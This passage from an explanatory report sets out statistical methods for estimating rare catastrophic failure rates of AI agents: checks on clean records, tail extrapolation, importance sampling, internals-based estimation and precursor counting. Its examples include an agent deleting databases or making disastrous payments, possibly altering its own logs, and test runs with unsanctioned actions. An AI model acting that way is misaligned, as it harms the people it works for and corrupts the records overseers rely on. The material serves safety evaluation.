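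The problem hardly arises for a deleted database, because people would still be around to report it. For a catastrophe that would leave no survivors, a reviewer can give the forecast under both views of whether the clean runs count as evidence. With the log-uniform prior, the chance of a catastrophe in the agent's next million runs is 42% if the 10,000 clean runs count and 66% if they do not.

### Splitting, discounting or dropping the record

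When a check fails, the company has three options. If it knows what changed and when, it is best to *split* the record where the rate may have changed and use only the relevant part. If the runs are dependent and the company can estimate the dependence at least roughly, it can *discount* the record by treating the runs as a smaller number of independent ones. If the runs could not have revealed the catastrophe, or nobody can defend a particular discount, the company has to *drop* the record and return to the prior and other evidence.

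Together, the reductions can be large. Suppose the catastrophe is a disastrous payment, and the agent has had access to the payment system only for its last 2,000 runs. If those runs are five repetitions of each of 400 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between repetitions, they are equivalent to about 667 independent runs. If only 90% of disastrous payments would have shown up in the log, the record is equivalent to about 600 independent runs. The rule-of-three bound is then 0.5%, about 17 times the bound from the original 10,000 runs.

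Before using a clean record, a reviewer should go through these checks:

| Check | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|
| Could one run affect another through files, messages, accounts or people? | Count each connected group as one trial. If nobody can identify the groups, drop the record. |
| Do minor failures cluster by prompt, customer or day? | Discount the record using the effective sample size, and try several correlations. |
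| Would a small doubt about independence change the conclusion? | Report the range of results and seek evidence about the source of dependence. |
| Have the model, tools, permissions or safeguards changed? | Split the record at the change. Use the older part only with a stated probability that it still applies, and run a contained trial of the new version. |
| Will deployment bring different users or tasks? | Split the record by type of use and make a forecast for each. |
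| Would the log have shown the catastrophe? | Discount for missed failures, and drop runs whose logs the agent could have altered. |
| Does the record omit withdrawn releases or companies that closed? | Add the missing cases, or drop the record. |
| Could the catastrophe have left nobody to report it? | Give the forecast with and without the record. |

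## Estimating rare failure rates with more than counts

Even when a failure-free record passes every check, testers can hardly use it to tell one very low failure rate from another, partly because a count records only whether each run failed. A language model computes a probability for every word fragment it might write next, so testers who can read those probabilities can also measure how likely a failure was in a run that didn't fail.

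The *elicitation probability* of a query is the probability that a single answer sampled from the model shows the unwanted behaviour. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, a tester who sends the query once has a 99.9% chance of seeing no failure, while one who sends it 10,000 times will see about ten. When a trial is one query with one answer, the per-trial failure rate θ is the average elicitation probability over the queries that users send.

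Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that testing one answer per query can miss most of the requests a model sometimes answers harmfully. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When the models always chose the most probable next word fragment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

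### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In a large deployment, much of the risk can come from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test will usually miss the worst of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mainly from the AI company Anthropic, forecast the worst query in a deployment from the riskiest queries in a test. Their method has four steps:

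1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/m, where m is the number of deployment queries, and convert the score there back to a probability.

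Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, is the reason to expect a straight line. For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the share above a given level falls almost linearly once the level is high enough. The ten highest scores in a small test may not be high enough for this to hold.

With this score, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the line from a test of 1,000 queries puts the riskiest query in 100 at 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 at 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and it keeps shrinking by a third:

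| Riskiest query in | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

If the line stayed straight and each query got one answer, 100,000 queries would produce at least one failure about 12% of the time, and the 1,000 test queries would produce no failures 99.9% of the time. But about 90% of the deployment risk would come from the riskiest 1 in 1,000 queries, and the test contains only one of those on average. The forecast therefore depends mostly on a part of the line with hardly any data.

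Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for 19 kinds of dangerous chemical or biological information, using four versions of Anthropic's Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The log-normal method did worse because the curve's shape depends mainly on ordinary queries, which are poor evidence about the extremes.

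The average error was still large, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 come from the same forecasts, the ones outside a factor of ten must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Going from 100 test queries to 1,000 cut the average error by about 0.7 powers of ten, but cut the error of the log-normal forecasts by less than 0.1.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence per topic, because one pass through the model is enough to compute it. A real failure can be worded in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, although 100 to 500 samples per query cannot measure very small probabilities. In every test, they drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the results don't cover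 a change in users or tasks.

Later work has mainly improved the inputs to such forecasts. Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with an estimate of the probability of any harmful answer. They had another model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, and found that harmless rewording could change the probability by several powers of ten, in one case from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. A reviewer therefore cannot treat one wording as representative of a request.

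One test used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst query among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was much easier than forecasting for a real deployment, because the second group was only about twice as large as the first. The split was also random, so both groups probably contained rewordings of the same requests.

### Importance sampling

Extrapolation needs elicitation probabilities as inputs, and these can themselves be too small to measure by repeated sampling. *Importance sampling* can measure them with far fewer samples. Testers alter the model so that it fails often, sample from the altered model, and give each failure a weight that corrects for the alteration. With N samples y₁, …, y_N, the estimate is

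(1/N) Σ h(yᵢ) p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ),

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the probability of the output under the original model, and q(y) is its probability under the altered one.

For example, suppose the agent can delete a customer's database through exactly two sequences of commands, A and B, and testers have two altered versions of it:

| Model | Chance of A | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
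| Original | 1 in a million | 9 in a million |
| First altered version | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Second altered version | 25% | 0.01% |

The first altered version makes both sequences 25,000 times as likely, so every failure gets a weight of 1/25,000. About 250 of 1,000 runs will fail, and the estimate is (250 × 1/25,000)/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is the true rate. Its typical error is about 5%. Testers who counted failures in the original model would need about 33 million runs to be as accurate.

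The method requires a reliable way to recognise a failure and access to both models' probabilities, which outside reviewers often lack. The altered model must also give a nonzero probability to every failure the original could produce.

Angell and colleagues altered models by shifting their internal activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes. They mixed the altered model with the original so that no output became impossible. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000. They checked the estimates against 10,000 direct samples per query and left out queries where those samples contained no failure. The comparison therefore supports the method only for probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 or more, although some of their estimates were far lower.

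Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested much rarer events, with probabilities down to one in a billion. They trained the altered model in small steps, each of which made the event more likely while penalising departures from the original model. The penalty was larger when the weights became too uneven. The researchers mostly chose harmless events, such as a particular word fragment appearing in the text, because they could calculate the true probabilities of these events another way.

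For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting training. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2 Small, an old, small model, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. The larger of the two models had 2.6 billion parameters, and checking the method on a larger model would have taken too much sampling.

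Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, find rare texts without training an altered model. They repeatedly cut a text short, let the model rewrite the ending, and accept or reject the change according to a score, so that the sample shifts towards rare texts. They used this to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the approach on their own events, it found none rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

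### Failures that the altered model never produces

The second altered version in the database example fails as often as the first, but almost always through sequence A. In 1,000 runs it will produce about 250 failures of type A and, nine times out of ten, none of type B. When there are no type B failures, the estimate will be one in a million, a tenth of the true rate. In most of the remaining cases, a single B appears with a very large weight, and the estimate is about nine times too high. Over many repetitions the estimates average to the true rate, even though almost all of them are far from it.

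Testers cannot detect this from the sample, because when no B appears, all the weights are equal, which is normally a sign of a precise estimate. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their training procedure, which adjusts the penalty using the weights observed so far. Those weights cannot show that the altered model covers routes it has not yet taken. They recommend training on a broad signal, such as any attempt to issue a delete command, even if many of those attempts would be harmless. Although a signal that is too broad wastes samples, one that is too narrow can leave out a route altogether.

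This problem has appeared in practice. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model with 8 billion parameters that fine-tuning had made less likely to write insecure code. They measured how fine-tuning had changed the model's probabilities, then reversed that change and continued past the original model until failures became common. For one programming task, the altered model's failures included none of the insecure programs that the fine-tuned model wrote in direct sampling. Two importance-sampling estimates of the failure rate were 1% to 2% of the directly measured rate.

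The main estimate uses the failures to work out how fast the failure rate changes with the size of the alteration, instead of reweighting them. It then extends that trend back to the fine-tuned model. In the paper's introductory example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at a point 5.5 steps from the fine-tuned model, where one step is the size of the original fine-tuning. If the failure rate fell by a factor of five with each step back, the fine-tuned model would fail about once in 58,000 answers. A factor of six would give a rate 2.7 times lower, so a small error in the trend causes a large error in the estimate.

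For 37 of 41 targets, the extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. Each target had at least five failures in direct sampling, so the test included only rates that direct sampling could measure, down to a few in 100,000. All the tasks were short pieces of code.

Reichherzer and colleagues compute an importance-sampling estimate from the same failures as a cross-check. A large gap between the two estimates is a warning, as it was for the task whose insecure programs never appeared. Agreement is less informative, because both estimates use the same altered model. For another task, all the estimates were too low, the extrapolated one by a factor of eight and the two importance-sampling ones by factors of about 18 and 24.

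### Estimating from the model's internals

Sampling methods require the failure to occur, even if only in an altered model. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate a failure's probability from the network's structure, without needing an example of the failure. Hilton described this work in the same talk as the date-triggered model.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) studies a simple version of the problem, which is how often a random input makes a model choose one particular word fragment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the main method that uses the model's internals. The method records the activations just before the output for each input in a sample, and splits each set of activations into a part that favours the fragment being studied and a remainder. It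 then combines every part with every remainder. A sample of 10,000 inputs gives 100 million combinations, enough to include events that never happened in the original sample.

This works only if the two parts vary independently. Suppose an output requires two internal conditions, each of which holds for 1 input in 1,000. If the conditions are independent, the output's probability is 1 in a million. If they always occur together, it is 1 in 1,000, and if they never do, it is zero. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, the method tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs.

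Hilton also co-wrote a 2026 paper on calculating a network's average output by tracking the distribution of its activations from layer to layer. According to Parulekar and Liu, this method can beat sampling, even for some rare events. But the result is for networks with random weights and simple random inputs, so it does not show that the method works for a trained language model.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

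Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. They score each set of activations by how far the chosen fragment is ahead of, or behind, the model's preferred one. They then set rising thresholds L₁, L₂, … up to the level at which the event occurs. The probability of the event is the product

P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ given score ≥ L₁) × …

At each threshold, the method discards the samples below it, copies the rest and changes the copies slightly without letting them drop below the threshold. With six steps of probability 1/10 each, the overall probability is one in a million. If each step used 1,000 independent samples, the typical error would be about 23%, and direct sampling would need about 18 million samples to be as accurate.

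In practice the copies are not fully independent. The method also moves them according to a fitted distribution that only approximates the model's real activations, so it may reach activations that no text could produce. Parulekar and Liu tested the method on models with one to four layers, for outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Its estimates were less biased than those from the method that recombines activations, but their errors varied more across outputs. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero.

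Such zeros are awkward to score, because the scoring rules in earlier work on these estimates, like the logarithmic score, break down at zero. Parulekar and Liu propose a rule that stays finite. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the penalty is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from q to p.

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero. The exponent α sets the penalty for estimates that are too low relative to those that are too high. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the low estimate gets nearly five times the penalty of the high one.

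This choice changed the ranking of the methods. With α = 1.5, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer one. With α = 2, recombining activations did best because its errors were mostly overestimates. A reviewer choosing a method for catastrophes may therefore prefer one with a larger average error if it mostly overestimates the risk. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as safety certification.

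### Precursors and escalation

Reviewers can also split a catastrophe into real events. A *precursor* is a less severe event that must happen, or usually happens, before the catastrophe, such as an unauthorised deletion that an engineer can still reverse. If the catastrophe can happen only through the precursor, then

catastrophe rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor escalates.

If there are other routes to failure, their rates have to be added. This formula is useful because precursors can be common enough to count.

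In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (8.2%) with safeguards off and internet access on. The 95% interval is roughly 4.5% to 14% if the runs were independent. This rate should not be expected in deployment, because safeguards would stop some of these actions and an agent without internet access could not attempt others. The rate also depends on which tasks the testers chose.

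Converting such a figure into a deployment rate means multiplying it by other factors, each of which needs its own evidence. Suppose safeguards stop 99% of unsanctioned actions, 1 deployment run in 1,000 involves a task like those in the test, and other tasks carry no risk. The deployment rate would be 8.2% × 1/100 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 1.2 million. If safeguards stopped only 90%, the rate would be ten times higher.

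This is still the rate of unsanctioned actions, not of catastrophes. If none of the ten precursors had escalated to a catastrophe, the chance of escalation could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Multiplying that by 8.2% gives a bound of 2.1% per run under test conditions. Applying the same rule directly to 122 runs without a catastrophe gives 2.4%, so counting precursors hardly improves the bound.

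The agent's record shows why. Suppose its 10,000 runs included 100 reversible deletions, none of which became permanent. The precursor rate is then about 1%, and the choice of prior barely affects it. But the record contains no escalations, so the forecast for that step depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior for the chance of escalation | Chance that the next precursor escalates | Chance that the next run is catastrophic |
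|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 102 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 202 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Log-uniform from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1 | 1 in 1,100 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 1 in 10,100 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

The last column nearly matches the earlier forecasts from 10,000 clean runs, including the hundredfold gap between the first and last rows. The disagreement about the prior remains, and the precursors have only moved it to the escalation step.

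Precursors become useful when testers can study escalation separately. The company could start the agent just after an unauthorised deletion, in an isolated copy of its systems, and see whether the loss becomes permanent. Only 1 ordinary run in 100 includes such a deletion, so 3,000 of these tests would provide about as much evidence as 300,000 ordinary runs. If none ended in permanent loss, the uniform prior's forecast would fall from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 310,000. This calculation assumes that escalation is as likely in the copy as in deployment, where backups may be older and engineers slower to respond.

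### Combining the evidence

A reviewer can use an estimate from any of these methods to update the prior, just as with a clean record. For each possible failure rate, the reviewer multiplies three numbers: the rate's prior probability, the probability of the clean record at that rate, and the probability that the method would produce this estimate at that rate. The third number has to come from testing the method against known rates.

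Suppose an estimate puts the agent's failure rate at 1 in 10 million. In the table, "accurate to a factor of ten" means that the method's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and about two thirds of its estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. That is close to the 72% that Jones and colleagues found for worst-query risk. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next million runs:

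| Evidence | Log-uniform prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 clean runs only | 42% | 99% |
| Also an estimate accurate to a factor of ten | 25% | 87% |
| Also an estimate accurate to a factor of two | 12% | 18% |
| Estimate treated as exact | 9.5% | 9.5% |

An estimate accurate to a factor of two brings the results from the two priors close together, which no clean record of realistic length could do. If the estimate is accurate only to a factor of ten, they remain far apart. The last row shows that, under the log-uniform prior, a reviewer who treated this rougher estimate as exact would understate the risk by more than half.

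A reviewer who can defend only a single belief can still use the estimate in conservative Bayesian inference. Under the log-uniform prior, the rougher estimate supports about 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 2 in a million. But a reviewer who relies on that belief alone has to allow for a rate of 2 in a million, which makes the worst-case chance of a catastrophe in the next million runs about 86%. To support a deployment of a million runs, the method would have to justify confidence in a much lower rate.

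The reviewer should also allow for failure routes that the method could not detect. Suppose that, before looking at the clean record, the reviewer assigns a 20% chance that the agent has such a route and a log-uniform prior to the route's failure rate. If the route existed, 10,000 clean runs would happen only 59% of the time, so the record lowers the 20% to 13%. Including this possibility raises the forecast from 25% to 29%. The clean record matters more here than for the routes the estimate covers, because ordinary runs can fail in ways no tester thought to look for.

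The 100 deletions that did not escalate are part of the 10,000 clean runs, so a reviewer who updates on both counts the same runs twice. The estimate must also describe the same event as the forecast. None of these methods has yet been tested on an agent that takes many steps with real tools, so a company that applies them to such an agent should assume a larger error than the published tests found.
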